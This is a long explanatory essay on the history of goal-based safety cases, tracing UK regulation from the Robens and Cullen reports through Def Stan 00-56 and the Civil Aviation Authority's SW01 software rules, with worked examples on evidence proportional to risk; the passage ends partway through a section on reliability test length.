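# From Def Stan 00-56 to UL 4600, AMLAS and frontier AI: how goal-based safety cases spread

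## What is a safety case, and what makes a standard goal-based?

A safety case uses evidence to argue, step by step, that people can safely use a system for a particular purpose in a particular environment. Companies write them for nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways, military equipment and medical devices, usually because a regulator or customer wants to be convinced before the system goes into service. A goal-based standard specifies what a supplier must show to be true but lets the supplier choose the methods, whereas a prescriptive standard requires particular steps, techniques or designs. Safety cases and goal-based standards often go together because a supplier who chooses the methods has to explain why they are good enough.

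In December 2004 the UK Ministry of Defence issued a goal-based safety standard, Def Stan 00-56 Issue 3. It has become associated with the ideas that the supplier should argue for safety in a safety case, that somebody should look for evidence against that case, and that the amount of evidence should rise with the risk. Similar ideas now appear in standards for cars and autonomous vehicles, in methods for assuring machine learning, and in proposals for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Much of this thinking is older than 2004, so it is hard to tell who took what from whom.

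### The rail and the cliff

In *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation*, Penny, Eaton and colleagues (2001), from the UK's Civil Aviation Authority and the safety consultancy Adelard, used a cliff to explain the difference between prescriptive and goal-based rules. A prescriptive rule requires the owner to fit a one-metre rail along the edge. A goal-based rule states that "People shall be prevented from falling over the edge of the cliff", and the owner may choose a rail, a hedge, a warden or a closed footpath. An inspector can check the rail with a tape measure, but has to judge whether the goal has been met, using evidence the owner must provide.

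Penny and colleagues objected to prescriptive rules mainly because of how they shift responsibility. An operator who need only carry out a list of actions has met its legal duty once it has done so. If people still get hurt, the blame falls on the rule and on the regulator who wrote it, although in law the operator is responsible for safety. Prescriptive rules also reflect past experience and the best practice of the year they were written, so in an industry with changing technology they can miss new dangers, create unnecessary ones, and eventually stop a firm from using better methods. Penny and colleagues thought the innovator better placed than the regulator to make a new design safe. They also argued that over-restrictive rules can act as a barrier to open markets and affect the cost and quality of what suppliers offer.

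The change to goal-based standards was difficult. Some contractors who had worked for several years under partly goal-based defence standards still struggled to make a reasonable safety argument. Safety expertise was scarce, firms often brought in safety staff only after the designers had finished, and the tests or fault records needed for an argument sometimes did not exist. The regulator now wanted evidence of how the product behaved, not just a record of the effort that went into making it safe.

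Most real standards lie somewhere between the two cliff rules. One example is DO-178B, a 1993 guideline for aircraft software, which *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) describes in detail. DO-178B lets a company decide how to write its software, but it also lists 66 objectives, covering such things as reviews, tests and documents, and the most critical software must meet all of them. The committee that wrote the guideline has therefore already chosen the evidence. With a safety case, the developer chooses the evidence as well as the methods, so it has to argue that the evidence is sufficient.

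### Robens and Cullen

Penny and colleagues traced British regulators' interest in goals to two official reports. The older one came in 1972 from a committee under Lord Robens, a former Minister of Labour, which had spent two years reviewing the law on safety at work. According to Ashton's *Why Robens?* (2022), the committee found that nine main groups of statutes, with nearly 500 lesser instruments under them, governed the subject. A new regulation took five years on average to get from first draft to publication, and one took fifteen. In five out of six accidents that employers reported under the Factories Act, nobody had broken a specific regulation, so stricter enforcement of the existing rules could have done little to prevent them.

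The committee concluded that there was "too much law of the wrong type". It placed the primary responsibility on those who create the risks and those who work with them. It wanted a short statement of general duties in statute, supported by codes of practice in preference to detailed regulations. Parliament wrote general duties of this kind into the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, qualified by the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable".

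The Trades Union Congress told the Robens committee that it did not accept a general duty of care as a replacement for specific requirements, and that standards would suffer if inspectors could prosecute only for breaches of general duties. The committee replied that it was "not advocating a slacker approach" and wanted to free inspectors for the serious problems. Ashton notes that people still dispute the point fifty years later.

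Robens wanted most employers to write a safety policy, which is much less than a safety case. Safety cases developed in the hazardous industries. According to Rushby, the UK nuclear industry had used them for plant design since the 1950s, after the Windscale accident of 1957, and legislation required them from 1965. In 1974 an accident at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people, and the new Health and Safety Executive (HSE) drafted regulations that would have required hazardous sites to produce something very like a safety case. Before the regulations came into force, a plant at Seveso in Italy released a large quantity of dioxin, and the European Community based a directive on the British draft.

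Offshore oil was still under an older regime on 6 July 1988, when an explosion and fires destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea and killed 167 men. Lord Cullen led the public inquiry, and the energy secretary, John Wakeham, summarised his report for the Commons when it came out in November 1990 (Hansard, 1990). Cullen's scheme combined safety cases with goal-setting. Each operator would have to prepare a safety case for its installations, and a new installation could not start work until the regulator had accepted its case. New regulations would mainly set goals, though Cullen expected that some detailed prescription would still be necessary. A committee under J. H. Burgoyne had already recommended goal-setting for the offshore industry in 1980, as the Labour MP Frank Dobson reminded Wakeham.

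According to Rushby, reportable offshore accidents in the UK fell by more than 75% within a decade, but it is uncertain how much of that fall was due to safety cases. *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992*, published by HSE in 1995, includes a survey of 21 companies by researchers at Aberdeen University. Nine companies said that the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems, while ten of the other twelve named Cullen's report as the main influence. Managers broadly supported the idea of the safety case but complained about paperwork, and many feared that the supporting regulations would bring back prescriptive rules.

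### Claim, argument and evidence

A claim is a statement that a safety case is meant to establish. The evidence consists of the facts that support the claim, and the argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. In all but the smallest cases, the top claim rests on sub-claims, which may rest on further sub-claims, until each branch ends in evidence.

Suppose the owner of the cliff has put up a fence and now has to justify it. The top claim is that walkers on the cliff path will not fall over the edge during opening hours. Two sub-claims support it. The first is that the fence will stop an adult who stumbles into it, and the evidence is a load test on the posts and wire. The second is that a walker cannot get round the fence, and the evidence is a survey of the whole boundary. The argument is that a walker can reach the edge only by breaking through the fence or going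 round it, so if neither can happen, no walker will fall.

Setting the argument out like this makes its gaps easy to see. Somebody could climb over the fence, or the cliff could erode until it no longer supports the posts. A folder of test certificates with no argument would not have prompted a reader to consider either possibility.

Even a good argument of this sort is not a proof. Rushby calls such arguments inductive, meaning that the evidence strongly supports the claim without guaranteeing it. Nobody can test every path through even a moderately sized program or know everything about the environment in which it will run. Deciding whether a case is good enough therefore takes judgement.

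Early nuclear safety cases were narratives about a design and the reasons for it. In the late 1970s the UK was considering an American reactor type that relied more on computers, including for emergency shutdown, and the engineers found no good way to fit computers into the narrative. According to Rushby, they responded by requiring an explicit argument from the evidence to the safety goals. However, people continued to write these arguments as continuous prose. In 1995 the York researchers Wilson, Kelly and McDermid reported that they always had to annotate and cross-reference an industrial safety case before they could find the argument in it.

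Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s, presents the argument as a diagram. The current rules are in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), published by Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC). A rectangle holds a claim, called a goal. A parallelogram holds the strategy, which explains how the sub-claims support the claim above them. A circle holds a solution, which is a reference to a piece of evidence. Other symbols record context, such as the opening hours of the cliff path, and assumptions, such as that the cliff will not erode. Adelard's method, claims-arguments-evidence (CAE), produces a similar diagram with different shapes and reversed arrows. Rushby finds a larger difference in emphasis, with CAE users putting more work into the written justification of each step and GSN users into the overall structure.

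A diagram can make a weak safety case look stronger than it is. The SCSC warns that using GSN does not establish that an argument is true. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* adds that poor use of GSN may give "an unrealistic impression of rigour", and that reviewers find it harder to notice what an argument omits than to check what it includes. The eroding cliff is one such omission.

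A hazard is a state of a system that may lead to an accident, such as a gap in the fence. A risk is ALARP, or "as low as reasonably practicable", when reducing it further would cost grossly more than the reduction is worth. HSE takes this test from court decisions, notably one from 1949. A safety integrity level is a grade that engineers give to a safety function to set how rigorously they must develop it.

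### How to tell whether one standard descends from another

The clearest evidence that an idea came from an earlier source is a citation or acknowledgement. For instance, the SCSC states that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on arguments heavily influenced early GSN. But a missing citation proves little, because committees do not always explain where a clause came from. A document in a reference list may also have contributed something other than the idea being traced.

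Shared wording can also be good evidence that one text drew on another. A circular from the Croatian Register of Shipping about construction rules for tankers and bulk carriers contains the cliff, the one-metre rail and the remark about "good technical and commercial reasons", almost exactly as Penny and colleagues had printed them. The match is too close to be chance, but it shows only that the passage was copied, perhaps through a third document, not that the ship rules themselves descend from British air traffic regulation. The IMO, the United Nations agency for shipping, says on its page *Goal-based standards* that its safety committee recognised in the 1990s that prescriptive rules could not cope with new ship designs. The rules may therefore have a history of their own, even if the circular's explanation of them was borrowed.

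People also carry ideas from one committee to another without citing anything. Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra wrote in *The future of goal-based assurance cases* that they had put some of their ideas into the Civil Aviation Authority's software standard and had taken them further in the software part of the new Def Stan 00-56. Two documents with the same advisers may resemble each other because of those advisers, even if neither document was modelled on the other.

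Dates alone cannot show that one standard derives from another, though they can rule it out. The air traffic rules were in force before the 2004 defence standard, so they cannot derive from it. Even this inference needs some care, because an idea may circulate well before the document containing it is published. Penny and colleagues, for example, described the air traffic rules in print while the rules were still a draft out for comment.

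Resemblance without any of these signs is weak evidence, because two documents may share an older source. GSN and CAE look like copies of each other, but Adelard names Toulmin as the basis of its method, and the SCSC names him as an influence on GSN. Someone who saw only the diagrams might conclude that York had copied Adelard, or the reverse.

Adelard's 1998 manual asked for a "convincing and valid argument" that a system was safe enough for "a given application in a given environment". The defence standard's wording is "compelling, comprehensible and valid", also for a given application and environment. The SCSC defines an assurance case, the general form of a safety case, as a "reasoned and compelling argument" about "a defined application in a defined environment". The phrase about application and environment could have come from either source. The word "compelling" suggests the defence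 standard, because Adelard's version doesn't use it, but one shared adjective is only weak evidence.

The idea that evidence should be in proportion to risk is harder to trace to a single source, because so many people had already asked for it. Rushby credits Robens with the principle that controls should be commensurate with risk. The first version of the aircraft software guideline, in 1982, let the rigour of development vary with the severity of a failure. By 1993, the guideline had 66 objectives for the most critical software and 28 for level D, the second-lowest of its five levels. The defence standard's own word for the idea is "commensurate", but Penny and colleagues had already written in 2001 that the regulator needed evidence "commensurate with the software risks".

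## What did the 2004 defence standard ask for, and how much of it was new?

Issue 3 of Def Stan 00-56, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems*, is dated 17 December 2004. Part 1 sets out the requirements in 22 pages, and Part 2 adds 82 pages of non-mandatory guidance. The standard binds a contractor only when a contract calls for it, but it can apply to almost anything the Ministry buys, including services. It covers a system from concept to disposal.

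The Ministry labelled Issue 3 "interim", and in June 2007 it published Issue 4 under the same title. According to the Ministry of Defence (2007), the new edition updated the content for clarity and removed the interim label. The chapter headings stayed the same, but some of the requirements changed. In 2004 the amount of safety work depended on the system's potential risk and complexity. The 2007 version added "the unfamiliarity of the circumstances involved". The Ministry also replaced the 2004 list of situations to which the standard applied, among them peacekeeping, tension and war, with a shorter list of trials, operations and training. Adding unfamiliarity goes beyond clarification, so other 2007 clauses may also differ from those contractors read in 2004.

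### The safety case clause

Clause 9.1 of the 2007 edition requires the contractor to produce a safety case on behalf of the Duty Holder, the Ministry official responsible for managing the system's safety. The safety case consists of a structured argument and supporting evidence, which together must provide "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case that a system is safe" for a particular use in a particular environment.

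This definition probably dates from 2004. *Safety and Assurance Cases* (Bloomfield and Bishop, 2010) quotes it from the revised standard, citing the 2004 edition. *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards* (Hamilton, 2005) also described Issue 3 as requiring safety cases with explicit arguments and compelling evidence.

Bloomfield and Bishop compare the definition with the one their firm, Adelard, published in 1998. The older version defined a safety case as "a documented body of evidence" that provided an argument, whereas the defence version defines it as an argument that rests on evidence. A contractor could read the older definition as a request for a large collection of documents. Kelly had seen the result in industry, and warned in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (2003) that a company could have a document called the Safety Case and still not have a safety case. Many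 of the safety cases he reviewed had hundreds of pages of failure analysis but little explanation of how the analysis related to the safety objectives, so the reader had to guess at the argument.

The reference to use and environment is there because nothing is safe in all circumstances. Kelly gives the example of a house brick, which is hard to call safe or unsafe without knowing its intended use.

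To count as "safe" under the 2007 edition, a system must have a risk that the contractor has shown to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) and either "broadly acceptable" or "tolerable". A broadly acceptable risk is low enough that nobody needs to prove it is ALARP. A tolerable risk is higher, and the Ministry may accept it only once the contractor has proved it is ALARP. When the contractor works out whether a further safeguard would cost grossly more than it is worth, the cost includes any loss of defence capability as well as money. The system must also meet any prescriptive safety requirements that apply to it, so the standard is not purely goal-based.

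Contractors had a good deal of freedom because most clauses did not specify how to comply. For that reason, the Ministry of Defence said in its 2004 guidance, there should be few technical reasons for departing from them. A bidder who still wanted to depart from a clause had to explain how the alternative would meet the intent of the standard, or why compliance was unnecessary. The bid also had to include a table showing which clauses the company would follow in full, and the Duty Holder had to agree to any deviation.

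### Argument and evidence in proportion to risk

The 2004 guidance describes proportionality as "fundamental" to the standard. A simple system may have few safety requirements and therefore a simple safety case. A more complex system, or one with a more demanding job, usually carries more risk, so the contractor must do more work to make it safe and to show that it is.

How much evidence the contractor has to provide depends on the potential risk, meaning the risk before anyone has added safeguards. Suppose a warship has a powered ammunition hoist that can crush a sailor who reaches into the shaft. An interlock that stops the hoist whenever the hatch is open makes such an accident very unlikely. If the contractor could use this low remaining risk to decide how much evidence to provide, it would need little evidence that the interlock works, even though the risk is low only if the interlock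 works. To avoid this circularity, the contractor has to start from the risk of the hoist without the interlock.

The 2007 edition applies the principle separately to the argument and to the evidence. Under clause 9.5, the argument must be commensurate with the potential risk, the complexity of the system and the unfamiliarity of the circumstances. A page of reasoning might be enough for a hand-cranked hoist, but a computer-controlled one needs reasoning about software faults, failed sensors and what happens when a technician switches it to maintenance mode. If the Ministry installs a proven hoist on a new kind of ship, the contractor has to argue that the hoist's service record is still relevant there.

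Clause 11.3.1 applies the same three criteria to "the quantity and quality of the evidence". It also requires the evidence to be compelling and, where possible, objective. Quality matters as well as quantity because a thousand repetitions of an unrealistic test may be weaker evidence than a few realistic tests.

Both clauses are weak because a contractor can work out from "commensurate" when to provide more, but not how much is enough. Under the 2004 guidance, the ultimate test was whether the Duty Holder accepted the safety case, so a contractor could work on a project for years before finding out it had done too little. The Ministry's remedy was to keep discussing the safety case with the Duty Holder and any regulators throughout the work. A company working to the aircraft guideline DO-178B has less of this problem because it can count how many objectives it has met.

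### An interlock and a warning label

Clause 11.3.1.1 of the 2007 edition requires the evidence for each safeguard to be commensurate with how much that safeguard reduces the risk. The hoist can illustrate this, with invented numbers.

Without safeguards, the hoist would cause one serious accident every ten years. The contractor fits the interlock and estimates that it cuts the frequency of accidents a thousandfold, to one in 10,000 years. It also puts a warning label on the hatch, which it estimates halves the frequency. Assuming the two work independently, the combined estimate is one accident in 20,000 years.

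Suppose one of the estimates is wrong. If sailors ignore the label, the true frequency is one accident in 10,000 years, which is twice the estimate but still very low. If the interlock does nothing, it is one in 20 years, a thousand times the estimate. Nearly all of the safety case depends on the interlock, so the contractor needs the best evidence for that.

The interlock needs far more testing than the label. To cut accidents a thousandfold, the interlock must fail no more than once in every 1,000 times that somebody opens the hatch while the hoist is moving. An interlock that fails exactly that often has a probability of 0.999ⁿ of passing n tests in a row, which falls below 5% after about 3,000 tests. So if the contractor runs 3,000 realistic tests without a failure, it can be fairly confident in the thousandfold claim. The label only has to work half the time, so five successful trials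 give similar confidence (0.5⁵ is about 3%).

The standard does not prescribe this calculation, and 3,000 tests would not be enough on their own. A new interlock on a clean test bench may behave differently from one that has spent six years in salt air, and a crew in a hurry may tape down the switch. The contractor would probably also want an analysis of how the components fail, a trial with worn parts, and a plan for inspections. A short trial with sailors and some published guidance on warning signs might be enough for the label.

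Two other requirements in the 2007 edition discourage a contractor from relying on the label just because the evidence for it costs much less. Under clause 10.7.1, the contractor should first try to eliminate the hazard, then use engineered safeguards, and only then rely on human behaviour. The remaining risk must also be ALARP, and a hoist that kills somebody every 20 years is unlikely to pass that test when an interlock is available at reasonable cost.

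Clause 11.3.1.1 has no fixed grades like safety integrity levels, so the contractor has to justify its choice of evidence for each safeguard. According to Bloomfield and Bishop, the Ministry dropped its software integrity levels when it merged the software standard, Def Stan 00-55, into the 2004 edition.

### Evidence of different kinds

Even very good evidence can be wrong. Clause 11.3.2 of the 2007 edition therefore requires diverse evidence, so that errors or uncertainties in one item do not undermine the whole argument. The contractor must agree its strategy for this with the Duty Holder.

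For the hoist, the contractor might support the claim about the interlock with both the tests and an analysis of the circuit. If a fault in the test rig hid some failures, the analysis might still reveal the problem, while another 3,000 tests on the same rig would not. The two kinds of evidence also need to be independent. If the engineers base both the tests and the analysis on a drawing that omits a manual override, both will miss it.

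This idea was in print well before 2004. Bishop and Bloomfield (1998), in *A Methodology for Safety Case Development*, recommended supporting a claim with two or more independent arguments, because the claim could still hold if one of them was flawed. They gave three types of argument. A deterministic argument applies fixed rules to reach a true or false answer, as in a mathematical proof that software meets its specification. A probabilistic argument uses statistics, such as the results of reliability tests. A qualitative argument rests on indirect signs of quality, such as staff skills. The analysis of the interlock circuit would be deterministic and the 3,000 tests probabilistic.

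### What the older defence standards already required

Def Stan 00-56 began as a companion to 00-55. In 1989 the Ministry published a draft of 00-55 that would have required mathematical proof and statistical testing for safety-critical software. This gave contractors good reason to say their software was not safety-critical, and according to Bloomfield and Bishop, the Ministry soon realised it needed a standard for the wider system.

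Geary, an engineer at the Ministry's Sea Systems Controllerate, writes in *The Background to Defence Standard 00-56* (1991) that work on the standard started early in 1989 from the existing procedures of a large defence contractor. The Ministry tried out the first draft on live projects and found that it oversimplified the classification of safety risks. The Ministry published the interim standard in April 1991. *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56* records that it covered hazard analysis and safety classification for the computer and programmable electronic parts of defence equipment.

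The 1991 standard was mainly a way of finding hazards and deciding which components mattered most. Geary complained that project safety committees often started work after the designers had made the important decisions, and then spent their time negotiating compromises. He wanted engineers to identify critical components early and concentrate on them. He also warned that without some acceptance of risk, the cost of analysis could become "disproportionate to benefit". Proportionate effort was therefore part of the thinking behind 00-56 from the beginning, thirteen years before Issue 3.

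Issue 2, published in December 1996, had chapters on safety requirements, system safety analysis and a test programme (Ministry of Defence, 1996). It had no separate chapter on the safety case, though another chapter may have covered it, such as the one on management and documentation.

The software standard went further. Section 7 of the Ministry of Defence's *Requirements for Safety Related Software in Defence Equipment* (Def Stan 00-55, Issue 2, 1997) is titled "Software Safety Case". It required, in the passage Kelly quotes, a "well-organised and reasoned justification based on objective evidence" that the software did or would meet its safety requirements. Bloomfield and Bishop call the standard the first to require a software safety case explicitly. They also credit it with multi-legged arguments, in which several lines of reasoning support the same claim, and with guidance that deterministic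 evidence is usually preferable to statistical, quantitative to qualitative, and direct to indirect.

The 1997 standard already assumed that the whole system would have a safety case, to which the evidence about software would contribute. Kelly also quotes the definition in JSP 430, the Ministry's ship safety handbook, which described a safety case as a "comprehensive and structured set of safety documentation" and listed what the documents should cover, such as analyses, acceptance tests and audits. Anyone who had written a safety case for a warship would have found the general idea of the 2004 standard familiar, although the ship definition did not mention an argument.

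Bloomfield and Bishop say that their own firm, Adelard, drafted the safety case requirements in the defence standards. They have an interest in the claim, which calls for some caution, but the defence definition does resemble Adelard's. They trace the ideas to the public inquiry into the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station, in which they had taken part, and then to a European research project and the British nuclear research programme. They say that their approach was similar to Toulmin's but "developed somewhat independently", although Adelard elsewhere names Toulmin as the basis of its method. A good part of the defence approach therefore came from nuclear engineers.

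### What changed in 2004

By the early 2000s, contractors had about a decade of experience with these standards and had suggestions for improving them. *Evolution of the UK Defence Safety Standards*, a 2003 paper by the York computer scientist McDermid, summarised the reviews and outlined the proposals for reworking 00-56. The Ministry also had its own programme for changing its standards, called Standards Breakthrough. McDermid's paper cites several possible sources for the rewrite, including a 2001 survey of three of the defence safety standards by the consultancy Frazer-Nash, the notes of a November 2001 workshop, and civil and American military standards.

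The main change was that the Ministry prescribed less of the process. The 1997 software standard had required a safety case but, as Kelly points out, it also contained many individual requirements about how to develop and assess software. A contractor had to follow these rules and then argue that the result was safe. Issue 3 removed most of the rules but kept the argument, so showing that a system was safe now depended much more on it. Issue 3 also applied this approach to the whole system, including people and procedures, and gave the safety case its own chapter.

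Hamilton thought the new approach would be especially useful for commercial off-the-shelf components. A company that sells a processor to thousands of customers is unlikely to have developed it according to British defence rules, and it cannot redo the work for one contract. Under a process-based standard, the Ministry would have to refuse the processor or waive the rules, but Issue 3 let the contractor use other evidence, such as tests or a record of reliable service, to argue that the processor was good enough for the job. Hamilton also expected difficulties, since contractors would have to learn to write safety arguments and Ministry staff would have to learn to judge them.

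Software was the hardest part. The Ministry declared 00-55 obsolete on 29 April 2005, expecting 00-56 to provide guidance on developing and buying safety-related software. Jolliffe (2014), in *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55*, reports that this guidance "proved elusive", despite several attempts to write it. The obsolete standard remained one of the most downloaded defence standards. The Ministry eventually decided to reissue 00-55, and an interim version came out in December 2014.

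The old standard's popularity suggests that many engineers missed having instructions, though people may have downloaded it for other reasons, such as contracts that still referred to it. Goal-based rules may suit the innovators Penny and colleagues had in mind, but a company with an ordinary design and little experience of safety arguments may be better off with a list of things to do.

### Later issues

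The Ministry of Defence revised 00-56 again in 2014, 2015 and 2017, and published Issue 8 in October 2023. Issue 8 keeps the definition of a safety case almost word for word and still requires diverse evidence. The Ministry's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), a procedure for its project teams, quotes the same definition.

According to the Ministry of Defence (2023), the main change in Issue 8 was to replace "should" with "shall" in all the requirements, to avoid "commercial ambiguity". In the standard, "should" marks a recommendation and "shall" a requirement from which the contractor may depart only by agreement. The 2007 edition had already used "shall" for its mandatory clauses, so the change looks like a return to older practice. The standard still does not prescribe engineering methods, and contractors can choose their techniques for analysing hazards if they justify the choice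 in the safety case. Issue 8 also has clauses on counter-evidence and notes on machine learning.

The 2004 guidance allowed a contractor to work to a different safety standard if it met the intent of 00-56. In Issue 8 the Ministry encourages contractors to use open, civil standards where possible, and suggests DO-178 for aircraft and ISO 26262, a functional safety standard, for road vehicles. The contractor must show that the civil standard suits the contract, analyse where it differs from 00-56, and add requirements to cover any shortfall.

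Issue 8 has no system of integrity levels of its own, because the Ministry intends to rely on civil and other existing standards as far as possible. A company that builds an army truck can therefore grade its braking software with a scheme from the car industry and use the results in a defence safety case. This reliance on other standards makes it harder to tell where a shared idea came from, since a recent defence document may have taken it from a civil standard.

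## Did UK air traffic software rules follow the defence standard or come before it?

Civil rules may have influenced the defence standard as early as 2004. In December 2002 the Civil Aviation Authority, the UK's aviation safety regulator, published SW01, a set of goal-based rules for software in air traffic control equipment. SW01 is part of CAP 670, the Authority's safety requirements for air traffic services. SW01 cannot derive from Issue 3 of Def Stan 00-56, which appeared two years later.

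The draft that Penny and colleagues described in 2001 came after the first version, which the Authority had produced with York Software Ltd. The Authority produced later versions with Adelard and another consultancy, CSE International.

However, SW01 came after the 1996 issue of 00-56 and the 1997 issue of its software companion, 00-55. The text of SW01 in the Civil Aviation Authority's *CAP 670 Air Traffic Services Safety Requirements* (2003) lists 00-56 among the standards describing the risk analysis that must come before SW01, and 00-55 among those that might help a supplier produce its evidence. So the air traffic rules came before the 2004 standard, but not before the series as a whole.

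### Where SW01 came from

According to Penny and colleagues, the first published example of this type of approach was SafeIT, a standards framework that Bloomfield and Brazendale wrote for the Department of Trade and Industry in 1990. SW01 also draws on Adelard's 1998 safety case manual, with its structure of claims, arguments and evidence. Bloomfield worked at Adelard and co-wrote the 2001 paper, so both sources came from people close to SW01.

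Penny and colleagues also mention two projects on off-the-shelf software. In November 1999 the Ministry of Defence had adopted a policy similar to SW01, though it had not yet produced detailed guidance on how to apply it. HSE was funding its own framework, also based on safety arguments. It is less certain that SW01 drew on these projects, because the paper mainly points out the similarity. But the Ministry was clearly moving towards goal-based rules for some software five years before Issue 3.

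The Civil Aviation Authority set goals because it wanted suppliers to be free to use any recognised software standard, partly to keep markets open. Standards from different industries have different requirements, so to get comparable assurance from all of them, the Authority limited which arguments and evidence it would accept. Penny and colleagues expected these limits to deter companies from preparing arguments that had no chance of success.

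### The objectives

SW01 applies to any air traffic system that needs software to meet a safety requirement. The organisation that runs the air traffic service, such as an airport, is responsible for meeting the rules, although its equipment suppliers usually provide much of the evidence.

The rule's prime objective is that the risks of using the software "have been reduced to a tolerable level". The 2001 draft also required the risks to be ALARP, as 00-56 does, but the published rule leaves this out. Besides making the system safe, the provider must have arguments and evidence to show the regulator that the risks are tolerable.

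Five more specific objectives follow from the prime one. In an appendix, the Civil Aviation Authority invites readers to check that all five are needed by negating each in turn and considering the consequences. The check is easy for a radar data processor, the computer that turns radar signals into aircraft positions on a controller's screen.

The provider must show that the software's safety requirements are the right ones (requirements validity). If they allowed position errors of up to five miles when controllers need errors below two, the software could meet them and still be dangerous. The provider must also show that the software meets the requirements (requirements satisfaction). If engineers show this by analysing the source code, they must be able to trace each safety requirement down to that code, since a requirement could get lost or altered on the way (requirements traceability).

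The provider must also show that other functions do not interfere with the safety functions. For example, a program that compiles monthly traffic statistics might use so much memory that the aircraft positions stop updating. Finally, all the evidence must relate to a known version of the software (configuration consistency). Test results for version 4.1 may be worthless if the airport installs version 4.2.

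The 2001 draft had four assurance objectives because it treated interference as part of traceability. The published version has five, although one of its appendices still refers to "the four assurance objectives", probably left over from the draft.

A safety requirement also has to be precise enough to check. SW01 lists seven attributes of software behaviour: functional properties, timing, robustness, reliability, accuracy, use of resources and tolerance of overload. Each requirement should cover all seven or explain why one does not apply. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Guidance for Producing SW 01 Safety Arguments for COTS Equipment* (2010) notes that providers often wrote a single requirement limiting the "corruption" of radar data, which is very hard to test. It gives an example of a better requirement, in which the probability that a position is wrong by between two and ten nautical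 miles must not exceed 6 in 10,000 per hour. This range needs the strictest limit because smaller errors are unlikely to cause an accident and larger ones may not be credible. Late updates have a separate requirement.

Only the objectives in SW01 are mandatory. The rest, including its advice on evidence, is guidance, and a provider may propose another method if the Authority agrees. The Ministry of Defence later divided Issue 3 of Def Stan 00-56 in a similar way.

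### Direct and backing evidence

Direct evidence is about the claim itself, such as the results of accuracy tests on the radar processor. Backing evidence shows that the direct evidence is credible and soundly based. For the accuracy tests, it might show that the test inputs resembled real traffic and that the testers worked independently of the designers.

SW01 recognises three main sources of evidence that software meets its requirements: tests, analysis of the design, and experience from systems already in service. Service experience needs particularly careful backing, because a processor that has worked well at a quiet airport may never have handled enough traffic to reveal a fault that appears when the screen is full at a busy one. According to the Civil Aviation Authority, the provider should show that the software, hardware and operating environment are identical or sufficiently similar,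 that the service records are complete, and that defects were reliably reported and analysed.

Under the guidance, providers should also state explicitly when a test, an analysis or service experience contradicts the claim that the software meets a requirement. If nobody can resolve the contradiction, the requirement does not count as satisfied. This text dates from June 2003, eighteen months before Issue 3. It covers how providers should handle unfavourable evidence they already have, which is less demanding than having to look for it.

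### Five levels of evidence

The amount of evidence a provider needs for each software safety requirement depends on the requirement's Assurance Evidence Level (AEL). To find the level, the provider first considers the worst thing that could happen if the software did not meet the requirement. The table gives the Civil Aviation Authority's five grades of consequence and the test evidence that each level adds. For example, a requirement at level 4 also needs all the evidence for levels 1 to 3.

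| AEL | Worst consequence | Test evidence added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No immediate effect on safety | Statements that the tests followed good practice and met their criteria |
| 2 | Slight reduction in safety margins | Test specifications, criteria and results, with measures of coverage |
| 3 | Major reduction in safety margins | Reports on whether the criteria, data and results were adequate |
| 4 | Large reduction in safety margins | Assessment by an independent department |
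| 5 | Complete loss of safety margins | Assessment by an independent organisation |

The provider can then lower the level if other parts of the system would prevent the accident. The radar processor starts at level 5 if its failure could lead to a collision. A separate channel that does the same job lowers this by two, to level 3. Monitoring lowers it by only one, while many strong defences can lower it by four. The Authority allowed these reductions because it thought that basing the level on the worst possible event alone would usually set it too high.

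SW01 lets an air traffic provider take safeguards into account from the start, provided they lie outside the requirement it is grading. The guidance for 00-56 instead bases the overall amount of evidence on the risk before anyone has added safeguards. The SW01 approach saves work on well-protected software, but a provider that overestimates the protection will collect too little evidence.

The provider assigns the levels, and the regulator reviews them when the system comes up for approval. The Authority considered it impractical to agree every change, since design decisions create new requirements and alter the levels of existing ones. A provider therefore has some reason to choose a low level and hope the regulator accepts it, although correcting a wrong level so late in the project could be expensive.

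Penny and colleagues wanted the levels to depend on more than the consequences of failure. They thought a regulator should also look harder at complex requirements, novel solutions and projects with long chains of inexperienced contractors. They tried scoring methods and decision graphs but could not find a procedure suitable for a regulation. The Ministry of Defence avoided this difficulty in 00-56 by naming complexity, and later unfamiliarity, without saying how to measure them.

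Penny and colleagues warn against confusing an AEL with a safety integrity level (SIL). In the industrial standard IEC 61508, a SIL points developers towards good practice for the reliability they want to claim, whereas an AEL indicates what evidence the regulator needs before it can approve the system. A committee using integrity levels may require a technique only at the higher levels. Under SW01, by contrast, providers test software at every level, but the evidence they give the regulator differs. At level 1 the regulator may accept a competent organisation's statement about the tests, while at level 5 it wants the full records and an outside assessment.

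The distinction is less clear at the top of the scale, where SW01 specifies particular kinds of reasoning. For example, it specifies "rigorous arguments" for timing at level 4 and "proof" at level 5. The glossary defines "proof" as "convincing evidence" that need not be mathematical.

### The second argument

At the higher levels, the provider needs a primary argument that the software meets its requirement and an independent secondary argument to make up for possible gaps in the first. The secondary argument does not have to establish the whole claim, but its result should not contradict the primary argument. It may use a different form of evidence, or a separate team may repeat the same kind of work.

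For a program's basic functions, testing alone may be enough at levels 1 and 2. From level 3 upwards, design analysis provides the main argument and testing supports it. Reliability at level 5 needs evidence from analysis, service experience and tests.

Penny and colleagues gave two reasons for this. As an argument gets deeper and more detailed, the people writing it become more likely to miss something. Evidence from a single source may also be insufficient to show that the target has been met, most often when it comes from reliability tests.

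### How long a test would take

When a provider relies mainly on statistical tests or service experience, SW01 sets the confidence level for the result at 95%. A standard calculation then gives the length of test needed, using the same reasoning as for the ammunition hoist's interlock but counting hours of running instead of individual tests.

If the radar processor fails at a constant rate of r failures per hour, the probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e⁻ʳᵀ. For 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, the test must be long enough that a processor with rate r would have only a 5% chance of running that long without failing. Setting e⁻ʳᵀ = 0.05 gives T = 3.0/r.

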